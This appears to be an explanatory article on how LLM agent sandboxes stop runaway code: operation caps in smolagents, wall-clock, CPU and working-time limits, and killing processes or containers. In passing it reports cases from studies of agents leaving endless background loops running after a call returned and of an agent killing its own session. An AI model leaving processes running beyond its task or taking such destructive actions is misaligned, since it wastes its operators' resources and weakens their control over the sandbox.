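# Execution Limits in the Code Sandboxes of LLM Agents: Stopping Infinite Loops and Cutting Off Correct Programs

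## Why does code written by an agent need an execution limit?

An LLM agent couples a large language model (LLM), which produces text, to software that acts on that text. When the model writes a program or a shell command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model then generates the next step. The code usually runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates it from the rest of the machine. Many sandboxes also impose an execution limit, which stops a program once it has used a set number of seconds or elementary operations. The main reason for the limit is that some programs never finish. But it also stops correct but slow programs, and an agent whose program is stopped this way may try again on part of the data and return an incomplete answer.

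### The agent loop

Programmers call the software around the model the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either an answer to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model responds without a tool call. The harness behind *scBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse gene-activity data from single cells, is simpler. It executes the first block of code in the model's response in a shell and returns whatever the shell printed.

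One pass through this cycle, in which the model acts and reads the result, is a turn. One execution of one block of code or one command is a run. (OpenAI uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can take in hundreds of tool calls.)

According to Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, the model receives output only when the application returns the result in its next request. Until then, the model cannot see how the run is going or intervene.

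### A program that never ends

Suppose the model writes this, meaning to add up the numbers from 0 to 9:

```python
total = 0
i = 0
while i < 10:
    total = total + i
print(total)
```

The line `i = i + 1` is missing, so the counter stays at 0, the condition `i < 10` stays true, and the loop repeats indefinitely. Python raises no error because each step is valid, and the program never reaches the line that prints.

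An infinite loop is a nuisance for a person at a keyboard, but it ends the task for an agent with no execution limit. The run never finishes, so the harness has no output to return, and the model cannot fix a mistake that it would probably spot at once. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "a blocked model can do nothing else". Meanwhile, the loop keeps a processor core fully busy. Anthropic warns that a command that never finishes "blocks the session forever" and advises developers to give every command a deadline. A command that waits for keyboard input hangs in the same way, even if it contains no loop.

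An infinite loop can do more than waste time. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* that, in a preliminary run, their smallest model entered a loop that filled the writable disk. They then made most of the file system read-only and capped the temporary folders at 8 and 2 gigabytes. A loop can also keep running after the call that started it has ended. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that tried to provoke agents into wasting resources, a request for monitoring led to two endless shell loops in the background, which continued after the call returned normally.

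A handful of anecdotes suggest that the harness should enforce the deadline rather than rely on the agent to stop its own program. Some harnesses let the model send keystrokes to a terminal while a program is running. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a trial with such a harness in which the terminal was stuck for 82 minutes. The agent first supposed that an earlier script was still running, then that the screen was still printing a file. It pressed the interrupt key several times, and later guessed that the terminal was waiting for the end of some pasted text. It could not tell whether the script was slow or the terminal was dead. In two trials with a different harness, the agent ended its own session by issuing a kill command whose search pattern also matched its own process. Codex takes a middle course by letting the model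 set an optional timeout with each shell command, but the model has to choose the timeout before it knows how the run will go.

### The halting problem

A short proof shows that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will end. Inspecting programs first and refusing to run those that would never end therefore can't replace an execution limit, even though inspection easily catches the loop above.

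The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Textbooks usually credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with solving it. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) traces the familiar argument to a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name to Martin Davis's 1958 book, though Turing had proved closely related results. The version of the argument that follows comes from Strachey (1965), a letter to *The Computer Journal*.

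Suppose someone has written a function `ends` that takes any program, always returns an answer, and is always right: `True` if the program would finish, `False` if it would run forever. Then anyone can write this program:

```python
def P():
    while ends(P):
        pass
```

`P` calls `ends` on itself and does the opposite of what `ends` predicts. If `ends(P)` returns `True`, `P` loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns `False`, `P` stops at once, so the answer is wrong again. Therefore no function can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program finishes.

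The undecidability of the halting problem rules out only a single test that covers all programs, always answers and never errs. Much is still possible if any of these conditions is dropped. A program without loops or recursion finishes, provided each of its instructions does. A checker that can answer "ends", "never ends" or "unknown" is useful if it rarely answers "unknown", and programmers have used such checkers to prove that Windows device drivers return control. Language models can help too. The models in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) were often good at predicting whether a program terminates, but much worse at supporting a prediction of non-termination with a proof that a verifier would accept. Such partial detection can supplement an execution limit.

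The halting theorem concerns idealised machines with unbounded memory, whereas a sandbox has a fixed amount. On a finite deterministic machine, one can in principle determine whether a program will end, because a program that never ends must eventually return to an earlier state. But a memory of only a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number more than 300,000 digits long, so waiting for a state to repeat could take far too long to be practical.

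Even a perfect checker would approve a program that finishes in a thousand years, which is no more useful to an agent than one that never finishes. An agent's sandbox therefore needs to stop runaway programs, meaning those that would never end or would run far too long to be useful, and a cruder test is enough for that. Gregory Chaitin remarks in the lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* that the difficulty disappears once there is a time limit, because you can learn whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year. A sandbox does the same on a smaller scale, stopping a program because of the resources it has used so far, without finding out whether it would have ended.

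Sometimes an execution limit only needs to stop infinite loops. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), agents wrote programs in four obscure languages, in some of which it is easy to write an endless loop by accident. The interpreters (the programs that execute the code step by step) counted instructions and stopped any run that reached ten million, returning an error instead of hanging the session. This limit caught loops, and none of the solutions in the paper's main results reached it.

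### A correct program that looks the same from outside

Heavier computation is less fortunate. Take a table of 50,000 records, say customers or chemical compounds, and the task of finding the two most similar. The direct method compares every pair:

```python
best = None
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        d = distance(records[i], records[j])
        if best is None or d < best[0]:
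            best = (d, i, j)
```

Comparing every pair among n records takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 1,249,975,000 for 50,000 records. Both loops run over fixed ranges, so the program ends, and it gives the right answer. At an illustrative rate of one million comparisons per second, it needs about 21 minutes. A cap of ten million operations would stop it before it had examined one per cent of the pairs, even if a whole comparison counted as a single operation. A deadline of 30 seconds, the value in Anthropic's sample code, would stop it after 2.4 per cent.

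After thirty seconds, this program and the broken counter loop are hard to tell apart from outside, because each has printed nothing and kept one core busy the whole time.

### Two errors

A limit can mistakenly stop a program that would have finished with a correct result, which is a false stop. It can also let a runaway program continue long after it has stopped being useful, while the agent waits and the machine stays occupied.

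Raising the limit cuts off fewer correct programs but lets infinite loops waste more time. If the deadline moves from 30 seconds to 25 minutes, the pair search finishes, but every loop with a forgotten `i = i + 1` holds up the agent for 25 minutes instead of 30 seconds. No setting avoids this tradeoff, because the limit depends only on the time or number of operations used, and when it takes effect, a slow program and an endless one have used the same amount. Reducing both errors requires either information about what the program is doing or a program that needs less computation.

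García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled the 3,600-second limit that their benchmark's standard harness sets for each attempt. The shorter limit cut off the slowest models disproportionately, which would have distorted the comparison of small models with large ones. With the longer limit, however, an attempt that has made no progress can occupy the hardware for two hours.

That limit covered the agent's entire attempt. If a limit covers only a single run, the agent can try again after a timeout. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a harness that kills each Python call after 100 seconds and returns the timeout as an ordinary error, which leaves the model "free to retry with cheaper code". If a limit covers the whole task, the agent cannot act after time runs out. In scBench, the harness then grades whatever is in the answer file, and a missing file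 scores zero. A false stop on a single run therefore loses that run's work and prompts a second attempt, which may be better or worse than the first, while a false stop on a whole task can lose the answer.

### Loops in the code and loops of turns

An agent can get stuck in a loop of its own turns even if every program it runs finishes quickly. For example, the model issues a command that fails in a second, then issues the same command again. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent repeating a failing action until it runs out of steps. The harness in that study checks for consecutive identical calls.

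*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the extreme case an infinite agentic loop, a failure in which a feedback path in the agent keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or handoffs to other agents, and no effective stopping condition covers that path. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary programming loops, although it may appear in the source code as a `while` statement, because the loop is in the software that drives the model and the model's output determines whether it continues. In one of the paper's cases, a planning component asks the model for a plan and asks again whenever it cannot parse the reply. Nothing caps the number of attempts, so a model that keeps returning malformed plans keeps adding to the bill.

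Hou and colleagues built a tool to find such loops by analysing an agent's source code without running it. The tool maps which parts of the code can trigger others, looks for cycles that reach a costly action or make the stored history grow, and checks whether a limit applies to them. It reported 74 suspected failures across 6,549 public repositories. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 per cent. The most common patterns were uncapped retries (17) and uncapped tool calls (16). In 65 of the 68 failures, the likely damage included exhausting the budget for model calls.

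The 47 projects make up about 0.7 per cent of the sample. The true share is probably higher, since the tool handles only certain frameworks and the team found seven more failures that the tool had missed. But reviewers confirmed each case by reading code, so they counted loops that have no limit rather than agents observed running forever. Reports of observed cases also need careful interpretation. *Agents of Chaos* reports a conversation between agents that lasted at least nine days and used some 60,000 tokens, but it later emerged that a user had been prompting them every few messages to continue.

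The usual defence is a cap on turns. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, allows 15 steps by default through its *max_iterations* setting, and its documentation warns that removing the cap could lead to an infinite loop. Hou and colleagues add that a cap helps only if it covers the path that repeats. Limiting an inner agent's turns doesn't stop an outer program from starting that agent again and again.

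A cap on turns does not end a run that hangs either. Suppose an agent with a cap of 15 turns submits the broken counter loop on its third turn. The harness checks the count against the cap only between turns, and the third turn never finishes, so the count stays at three. A detector of repeated calls also fails because there is only one call to examine. But a deadline on each run will not end a loop of turns in which every run takes a second.

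Harnesses therefore combine limits. The scientific-laws benchmark limits each Python call to 100 seconds and each task to 30 turns, the last reserved for the final answer, so Python can run for at most about 48 minutes per task. scBench allows 100 steps, 300 seconds per command and, by default, 600 seconds for the whole task. A hundred commands of 300 seconds would take more than eight hours, so the 600-second limit determines how much heavy computation an agent can do. Under those rules, an agent could split the 21-minute pair search into runs of under 300 seconds each, but the task limit would still end the attempt with fewer than half the pairs compared.

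## How does an interpreter count operations and stop a program?

An interpreter runs a program one step at a time, so it can count the steps and stop the program when the count reaches a cap. smolagents, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face, limits its agents' programs this way. The agents write their actions as Python code, and by default a component called LocalPythonExecutor runs that code on the developer's machine.

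Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that the company built its own Python interpreter, LocalPythonExecutor, instead of using the standard one, to add a first layer of security. For example, it lets code import only modules on an approved list, and it caps the total number of elementary operations "to prevent infinite loops and resource bloating". The cap is ten million operations. A separate cap allows a `while` loop at most one million iterations.

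### How the count works

The executor first parses the code into a syntax tree, in which each node is a piece of the program and the nodes below it are its parts. For the statement `total = total + i`, the top node is an assignment. Below it is an addition, and below the addition are the names `total` and `i`. The executor needs the sum before it can make the assignment, and it needs the values of both names before it can compute the sum, so it works down the tree to the names and passes the values back up.

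Hugging Face's documentation does not define an elementary operation. The sketch below uses the simplest definition, one operation for each node that the executor evaluates:

```text
MAX_OPERATIONS       = 10,000,000
MAX_WHILE_ITERATIONS =  1,000,000
operations = 0

run(code):
    tree = parse(code)
    for each statement in tree:
        evaluate(statement)

evaluate(node):
    if operations >= MAX_OPERATIONS:
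        raise an error and end the run
    operations = operations + 1

    if node is a number:         return it
    if node is a name:           return the value stored under it
    if node is an addition:      return evaluate(left) + evaluate(right)
    if node is a function call:  evaluate the arguments, call the function,
                                 return its result
    if node is a while loop:
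        iterations = 0
        while evaluate(condition) is true:
            for each statement in the body:
                evaluate(statement)
            iterations = iterations + 1
            if iterations > MAX_WHILE_ITERATIONS:
                raise an error and end the run
    (and so on for the other kinds of node)
```

In the documentation's example, the infinite loop `while True: pass` ends with an error that identifies the line and gives the reason: "Maximum number of 1000000 iterations in While loop exceeded". A correct loop that needed 1,000,001 iterations would produce the same message. The error therefore shows the model which loop ran too long, but not whether it would have ended.

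### Which cap comes first

A `while` loop that uses fewer than ten operations per pass reaches the cap of one million iterations before the cap of ten million operations. If it uses more than ten, it reaches the operation cap first.

The broken counter loop from the previous section repeats `total = total + i` while `i < 10`. The interpreter counts three operations for the condition, one each for the comparison, the name and the number. It counts four for the statement, one each for the assignment, the addition and the two names to the right of the equals sign. The `total` on the left only labels the result, so the interpreter doesn't evaluate it. At seven operations per pass, the loop reaches a million iterations after about seven million operations, and the iteration cap stops it.

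Restoring the missing line, `i = i + 1`, and changing the bound gives a correct program for adding up the first five million whole numbers. However, each pass now takes eleven operations, so the operation cap stops the program during pass 909,091.

| Loop | Operations per pass | Cap reached first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while True: pass` | 2 | iterations, after about 2 million operations | runaway program |
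| Counter loop without `i = i + 1` | 7 | iterations, after about 7 million operations | runaway program |
| Repaired loop, five million passes | 11 | operations, during pass 909,091 | false stop |

The iteration cap therefore mainly stops very short loops sooner. The operation cap covers everything else, including endless loops without a `while`, such as `for i in itertools.count():`. The `itertools` module is on the approved list in Hugging Face's example.

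### The pair search under the cap

The search for the two most similar records among 50,000 makes 1,249,975,000 comparisons. If each comparison takes ten operations, the search needs about 12.5 billion operations, or 1,250 times the cap.

To find the largest file that would fit, let C be the cap and k the number of operations per pair. The search finishes if

k × n(n − 1)/2 ≤ C,

so n can be at most about √(2C/k). With C at ten million and k at ten, the cap leaves room for a million pairs. A file of 1,414 records has 998,991 pairs and fits, while a file of 1,415 records has 1,000,405 and does not.

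Ten operations per pair is a low estimate. Under the sketch's counting rule, the inner loop of the pair search uses 18 per pair: eight to look up the two records, call `distance` and store the result, and ten to compare it with the best so far. If the model also wrote `distance` in ordinary Python, every step inside that function counts too, and the total could easily pass 100 per pair.

| Operations per pair | Pairs that fit under the cap | Largest file |
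|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,414 records |
| 20 | 500,000 | 1,000 records |
| 100 | 100,000 | 447 records |

Because of the square root, the number of records the search can handle is fairly insensitive to the number of operations per pair, but raising the cap also helps less than proportionally. Raising it tenfold, to 100 million operations, would extend the ten-operation search only from 1,414 records to 4,472. The cap is much less restrictive for work that grows in proportion to the file. One pass over all 50,000 records at ten operations each uses 500,000 operations, a twentieth of the original 10 million cap. An agent could therefore clean, filter and average the whole table, then fail at the first step that compares every pair of records. If it cut the table down to 1,414 records, the search would finish, but the closest pair would be among them only by luck.

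The cap is also tight when measured in time. At the previous section's assumed rate of a million comparisons per second in ordinary Python, checking the million pairs that fit under the cap would take one second.

### When the count returns to zero

An operation cap can be a per-run limit or a per-task limit, depending on when the counter resets. The sketch sets `operations = 0` once, so all runs in a task would share ten million operations. Moving that line inside `run` would give each run its own ten million. The executor keeps its variables between runs, but Hugging Face does not document whether the count carries over too.

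The agent cannot finish the pair search within the turn caps in the previous section, whether each run has its own allowance or all runs share one. With separate allowances, it can compare a million pairs, store the best one and its place in the search, and continue in the next run. It would need 1,250 runs, but the caps ranged from 15 to 100 turns, and even 100 runs would cover only 8 per cent of the pairs. With a shared allowance, it would cover 0.08 per cent, however it divided the work.

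The difference is large for a task made up of many moderate computations. Twenty runs of two million operations each would all succeed if each run had its own allowance, but if they shared one, the sixth and all later runs would fail.

### What the count misses

The repaired loop, which adds up the first five million whole numbers, needs 55 million operations. This line gives the same answer:

```python
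total = sum(range(5000000))
```

Calling `sum` on the five million numbers counts as about four operations. `sum` is part of standard Python, and its loop is compiled machine code. The executor evaluates the node for the call, passes in the argument and waits for the result. It counts no operations while `sum` adds the numbers, because a compiled function has no syntax-tree nodes.

The pair search can take the same route. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, performs arithmetic on whole arrays in compiled code. If `X` is a table of numbers with one row for each record, this version compares each record with all the later ones at once:

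```python
best = None
for i in range(n - 1):
    gaps = ((X[i + 1:] - X[i]) ** 2).sum(axis=1)
    j = gaps.argmin()
    if best is None or gaps[j] < best[0]:
        best = (gaps[j], i, i + 1 + j)
```

Each pass of this loop counts as about 30 operations under the sketch's rule, so 50,000 passes use about 1.5 million, or 15 per cent of the cap. The program still makes all 1,249,975,000 comparisons, which take 25 seconds at an assumed 50 million per second, whereas the interpreter stops the plain version after the equivalent of one second of ordinary Python.

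The operation count measures how much of the work the model wrote out in Python, which can differ enormously from how much work the machine does. A model that knows NumPy can often stay under the limit by rewriting a slow loop as NumPy calls, provided the developer has allowed the library. Hugging Face's example explicitly approves NumPy when it creates the executor, and without that approval the import raises an error. The list of approved imports therefore affects how much computation an agent can do, as well as security.

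Compiled calls can also hang, and the count then gives no protection at all. The modules `time`, `queue` and `re` are all on the approved list in the same example, and each offers a way to get stuck:

- `time.sleep(86400)` waits for a day at a cost of two operations.
- `queue.Queue().get()` waits for an item to arrive in an empty queue. If nothing ever adds one, it waits forever.
- `re.match('(a+)+$', 'a' * 40 + 'b')` searches for a text pattern. The pattern can split up the letters in a huge number of ways, and the search tries them all before it fails. Each extra letter roughly doubles the time.

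A model is unlikely to write the first by accident, but the other two are ordinary programming mistakes. In all three cases, the counter stays at a few operations, and the executor cannot check it again until the call returns.

Memory has the same problem. The expression `[0] * 10**10` requests about 80 gigabytes and costs six operations.

### From loop caps to a clock

Hugging Face seems to have had a stricter rule before it adopted these caps. *Agents Notebook*, a thread on the company's forum whose full title includes "While is not supported?", suggests that an early interpreter for its agents did not accept `while` loops. A user in the thread reported that the interpreter also rejected the harmless call `.count(1)` on a list, because it would run only the functions on its list of tools, and asked whether this was for safety. Banning `while` removes the most common kind of endless loop,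 but it also rules out every correct program that needs a `while` loop.

By 2024, the agent interpreter in Hugging Face's Transformers library accepted `while` loops and capped their iterations. One of its automated tests runs an infinite loop in which `i` starts at 0 and decreases by 1 as long as it is below 3 (Hugging Face, 2024). Python's integers have no lower bound, so without the cap, the loop would run until the machine ran out of memory. The test passes only if the interpreter raises the error about too many iterations.

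smolagents added a time limit to its local executor later. The tutorial for version 1.13.0 lists the operation cap among the executor's safeguards but no time limit, and users of at least one wrapper built around the executor are told that it has no wall-clock timeout and relies on the two counts instead. The release notes for version 1.16.0, reposted by NewReleases, list a new "timeout mechanism for code execution" among the improvements to the local executor but do not name a setting. In the version 1.25.0 edition of Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the setting is `timeout_seconds`, which defaults to 30 seconds and which a developer can turn off by setting it to `None`.

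The time limit catches much of what the operation count misses. A program that sleeps for a day is stopped after 30 seconds, provided that the timer can interrupt the call. But the time limit also stops some correct programs that the operation count would allow. At the assumed speed, the NumPy pair search takes 25 seconds for 50,000 records and passes both limits. With 60,000 records it would take 36 seconds and be stopped, even though it would use only about 1.8 million operations.

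A program reaches the cap of ten million operations before the 30-second deadline only if it averages more than 333,333 operations per second. Plain loops tend to reach the cap first, while programs that spend their time in compiled libraries or waiting for a reply reach the deadline first. A developer who upgrades from an old version could therefore find that long library calls, which used to run without any limit, now fail after 30 seconds.

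### Not a security sandbox

The operation cap guards against mistakes, but a malicious program can still do a lot of harm within ten million operations. In an example from the 1.13.0 tutorial, the developer has approved Pillow, an image library, and a loop saves an image 10,000 times. The loop raises no error because 10,000 iterations is only a hundredth of the iteration cap, but such a program could fill the disk with files.

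Hugging Face's descriptions of the executor conflicted in version 1.25.0. *Python code executors* called it suitable for running untrusted code, but the project's description, *smolagents 1.25.0*, stated that it "is not a security sandbox". The 1.26.0 edition of *Python code executors* adopts that warning and directs developers with untrusted code to a remote executor, which runs the code in a container or on a separate service.

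The executor is still a sandbox in the loose sense of a restricted environment, and its limits stop ordinary infinite loops. But a developer who switches to a remote executor for security may lose the operation cap, because the remote executors run code in other Python environments and their documented settings don't include one. One of them, which runs Python in WebAssembly, has a default timeout of 60 seconds.

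### Other ways of counting

Whether a cap of ten million operations is high enough depends on what the interpreter counts and what the programs have to do. The 2026 study of agents writing in obscure programming languages also set its cap at ten million, and its main solutions never reached it. But its interpreters counted instructions in those languages, not nodes of a Python syntax tree, so the two caps allow different amounts of work. More importantly, its tasks did not require heavy computation. The study is good evidence that a cap of this size can be harmless for small programming puzzles, but it provides no evidence about an agent that has to compare 50,000 records.

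Rhai, a scripting language that developers embed in larger programs, lets the developer choose the cap. According to Rhai's *Maximum Number of Operations*, there is no limit by default, and the count is intended only as a very coarse measure of how much processor time a script has used. For example, in one of Rhai's automated tests, a cap of 500 operations lets a `while` loop of 20 passes finish but stops an empty `for` loop of 500 passes, because each pass uses up operations even when the loop body is empty. The test then sets the cap to zero, which means unlimited, and an empty loop of 10,000 passes runs to the end.

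Some systems use several counters. Curiosity's *Limits* describes a script interpreter that allows 10,000 iterations of any single loop, 1,000,000 iterations across the whole script, and 30 seconds of wall-clock time. The script-wide limit is there for nested loops, because two loops of 10,000 iterations, one inside the other, would run 100 million iterations without either exceeding the single-loop limit. But the single-loop limit can stop a script whose work grows only in proportion to the size of its input. A script that reads 50,000 records one by one would exceed it after 10,000.

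An interpreter can also count only uninterrupted work. Guild's *Troubleshooting agents* describes a runtime that stops an agent's code after it runs 10,000 steps in a row without yielding, or pausing to let other work proceed. This limit is meant to prevent out-of-memory crashes. A long computation can stay within it by yielding regularly, but an endless loop that yields on every pass can too, so something else has to stop that loop.

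An interpreter can also limit programs without counting operations. Pydantic's *Resource limits* describes Monty, a Python interpreter with separate limits on running time, memory, the number of memory allocations and the depth of recursion (functions calling themselves). These limits are closer than an operation count to the resources a developer wants to protect. However, an empty infinite loop needs hardly any memory, so the time limit has to stop it.

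WebAssembly can be used to count much of the work that the smolagents count misses. It is a low-level instruction format into which compilers can translate programs from many languages. Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly code, can start a program with a fixed number of units called fuel. Most instructions use one unit, and the program stops with an error when the fuel runs out. If a developer compiles both the Python interpreter and NumPy to WebAssembly, the loops inside NumPy also use fuel, so the count includes the work NumPy does in the fast pair search.

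A program uses no fuel while the surrounding system carries out a request for it, such as reading a file or waiting for a reply, unless the developer deducts fuel for the wait. A fuel budget is also harder to interpret than a count of syntax-tree nodes, because a single step of a Python program can take many WebAssembly instructions. Ten million units of fuel would therefore run much less Python than ten million syntax-tree nodes.

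### Repeatable stops and slower programs

The main advantage of counting over timing is repeatability. Under the sketch's rule, the repaired loop fails during pass 909,091 on both an old laptop and a new server. With a deadline, the loop would get further on the server than on the laptop, and less far when the server was busy. Counting prevents a slow machine from turning a benchmark pass into a fail, and a developer who is debugging can rerun the program and see it stop in the same place.

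This holds only if the program gets the same data and random numbers on each run and the interpreter counts operations the same way, which a new version might change. Adding a time limit also weakens the guarantee. smolagents added a 30-second deadline, so a program that needs about 30 seconds may finish on one machine and fail on another, even if it is far below the operation cap.

This approach slows programs down, and in smolagents most of the slowdown comes from the way the executor works. Standard Python translates a program into compact instructions once and then carries them out in compiled code. LocalPythonExecutor, which is itself a Python program, makes at least one Python function call each time it evaluates a node. Checking and updating the operation count adds little time by comparison.

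Counting operations takes up a larger share of the running time in a faster interpreter. Rhai lets developers remove its safety checks, including the operation limit, for better performance at higher risk. Wasmtime adds instructions to the compiled program to track fuel. Because these take time to run, it also offers a faster alternative, in which the program only checks now and then whether an outside timer has passed a deadline. This still stops infinite loops, but the program may stop at a different point each time.

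## How does a time limit stop a program, and what is lost?

A time limit needs a clock and a way to stop the program. The choice of clock affects which programs run out of time. The stopping method determines whether a stuck program ends and how much of its work the agent can still use.

### Wall-clock time and CPU time

Wall-clock time is what an ordinary clock measures, including any waiting. CPU time is the time processors spend running the program, added up over all cores.

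Suppose a program needs to wait 60 seconds for a slow server to send a table, and to compute for a tenth of a second. A wall-clock limit of 45 seconds would stop it before the table arrived. A CPU limit of 50 seconds would let it finish, because waiting uses almost no CPU time. But if the server never replied, the CPU limit alone would let the program wait forever.

Suppose a program needs eight cores for ten seconds. That is 80 seconds of CPU time, so the 50-second CPU limit stops it after 6.25 seconds, long before the wall-clock limit.

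Some sandboxes limit both wall-clock time and CPU time. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) gave agents access to SageMath, a system for symbolic and numerical mathematics. Each run could use two cores, 45 seconds of wall-clock time and 50 seconds of CPU time. A program that uses one core reaches the wall-clock limit first. If the CPU limit adds up the time used on both cores, a program that keeps both busy reaches it after 25 seconds.

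How a CPU limit counts time depends on how the developer sets it. healeycodes' *Running Untrusted Python Code* uses `setrlimit`, a system call that lets a process restrict itself and the processes it starts. Linux adds up the CPU time of all the threads in a process but counts each process separately, so a program that splits its work between two processes gets the full time limit for each.

### Working time

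Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating AI models, offers a third measure. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines working time as clock time minus the time that an attempt spends waiting. Waiting includes time spent on:

- queueing for a model connection or a free sandbox slot
- retrying a failed model request, and pausing before the retry
- getting a tool call approved, or a question answered by a person.

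Overlapping waits count only once. If one part of the attempt is waiting while another runs a model request, a tool call or a sandbox command, the attempt normally counts as working.

For example, suppose an attempt takes 30 minutes. It waits 12 minutes because of rate limits and 5 minutes for a sandbox slot, and the two waits overlap for 2 minutes. If nothing else is running during the waits, the attempt has waited for 15 minutes and worked for 15.

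Working time, unlike CPU time, includes the time a sandbox command spends waiting. A command that waits three minutes for an unresponsive server adds three minutes of working time and almost no CPU time. Measuring working time mainly keeps delays in the evaluation's own infrastructure from counting against the agent.

Working time can also undercount computation, because a background process in the sandbox may keep running while the attempt counts as waiting. UK AISI therefore advises developers to set a clock limit as well. Its example sets a working limit of 10 minutes and a clock limit of 30 minutes for the whole task, and a per-run limit of 3 minutes for shell commands. The per-run limit prevents one bad command from using up the whole attempt.

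Inspect checks working time only at certain points, such as when the agent calls the model. A command that starts nine and a half minutes into a ten-minute limit can therefore run for its full three minutes and take the attempt two and a half minutes over.

### A timer inside the process

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to put a timer in the same process as the program. On Linux, Python can have the operating system send a signal after, say, 30 seconds. Python then interrupts the program between two steps and raises an exception, as if an error had occurred at that point.

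This stops the loop with the missing `i = i + 1`. It also stops `time.sleep(86400)`, because a signal can interrupt a sleep. But Python treats a call to a compiled library as a single step. If NumPy is factorising a huge matrix when the signal arrives, Python cannot raise the exception until NumPy returns. If a compiled call hangs and does not check for signals itself, Python never raises the exception.

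Inspect's clock limit has a similar weakness, because it cancels the agent's work only when the code next pauses to wait for something else. The harness can usually stop waiting for a sandbox command, but a long calculation in the harness's own process delays the cancellation.

A program may also catch the exception and carry on. ChatNoir's *Resiliparse Process Guards* describes a timer that checks the running time every half second by default. In its example, the program catches the timeout and leaves its loop, which gives a careful programmer a chance to tidy up. Code that tolerates bad records can catch a timeout by accident:

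```python
for record in records:
    try:
        cleaned.append(clean(record))
    except:
        continue
```

If time runs out inside `clean`, the bare `except` catches the timeout exception as if it came from a bad record. The program drops that record and continues, and if the timer fires only once, nothing else will stop the program.

When a run exceeds its time limit, Monty, Pydantic's Python interpreter, raises a `TimeoutError` that the code in the sandbox cannot catch. According to Pydantic, the interpreter checks the clock every 256 instructions, and some of its built-in loops check it every 64 items. Other built-in operations, such as converting a string to upper case, always run to the end without checking it.

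This usually delays the stop only slightly, but the delay can be long when Monty compares nested tuples. A program that starts with a small tuple and repeats `x = (x, x)` 40 times creates only 40 new tuples, but there are about a trillion paths through them. If the program compares two such structures, Monty can follow every path without checking the time.

Monty therefore also enforces time limits from outside the interpreter. Each session runs in a worker process, and the host can kill a worker that misses its deadline. When a developer sets a time limit on the code, the host by default gives the worker one extra second to stop by itself before killing it. Pydantic also provides a separate deadline, `request_timeout`, after which the host kills the worker whatever the code is doing.

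Monty's own clock runs only while the interpreter is executing code. It pauses while the host handles a request from the program, so a one-minute call to a host function doesn't count toward the time limit. A program could exploit this by making endless requests, so Pydantic caps them at 1,000 per session by default. Sleeping doesn't count as execution time either, but by default each sleep ends after at most ten seconds, whatever duration the program specifies.

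### An abandoned thread

A harness can also run the program in a second thread and stop waiting for it at the deadline. The model receives a timeout message, but the program may still be running, because Python has no general way to kill a thread from outside.

The abandoned thread still occupies a core and holds its memory. It shares variables with the rest of the process, so it may change a table that the agent's next run is reading. It may also write its output file several minutes after the model received the timeout message, overwriting a newer result.

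This method cannot stop a hanging library call, and sometimes the harness cannot even stop waiting for one. In standard Python, only one thread can run Python code at a time. NumPy often lets other threads run while it computes, but Python's text-pattern matcher does not. The pattern search from the previous section, `re.match('(a+)+$', 'a' * 40 + 'b')`, would therefore block the thread that is supposed to report the timeout.

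### A killed process or a removed container

The harness can reliably stop a hanging library call by running the program in a separate process and having the operating system kill it. On Linux, a program cannot catch or ignore the kill signal, which works even if Python never reaches its next step. The main exception is a process stuck in certain operating-system calls, for example on a failed network drive. Such a process may not end until the call returns.

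In the example by healeycodes, one Python process starts another and calls `communicate` to wait two seconds for its output. At the deadline, `communicate` raises an error but does not kill the second process, which keeps running unless the harness kills it.

Killing a process does not necessarily stop the processes it started. If the harness starts a shell and the shell starts Python, killing only the shell can leave Python running, so the harness needs to kill the whole process group. Even then, a loop that an agent has deliberately started in the background may survive, because it may belong to a different group.

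Removing the whole container ends every process inside it, including leftover background loops. A container is an isolated environment with its own processes and file system. Snopov and Magai ran SageMath in temporary containers, and the host forcibly removed any container whose run exceeded the wall-clock limit.

The harness also needs to report to the model why the program stopped. Snopov and Magai used different labels for timeouts, errors in the code, crashes and failures of the container software. An exit code alone can be ambiguous, because a process killed for using too much memory can return the same code as one killed for running too long. The tool that c-research documents therefore returns a message that mentions a resource limit and lists the limits in force.

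### What survives

| Stopping method | Can it stop a hanging library call? | Variables in memory | Files already written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer inside the process | Only if the call responds to the timer | Usually kept, perhaps half-updated | Kept |
| Abandoned thread | No | Kept, but the thread may still change them | Kept, but the thread may still change them |
| Killed process | Yes, with rare exceptions | Lost | Kept, perhaps incomplete |
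| Removed container | Yes, with rare exceptions | Lost | Lost unless stored outside the container |

Printed output is often lost too. When Python sends its output to another program instead of a screen, it usually collects about 8,000 characters before passing them on. Suppose the pair search prints its best result so far after every 1,000 records, using 40 characters each time. Over all 50,000 records it prints 2,000 characters, so if the harness kills it just before the end, every line is still in memory and the model receives none. Printing with `flush=True` sends each line immediately.

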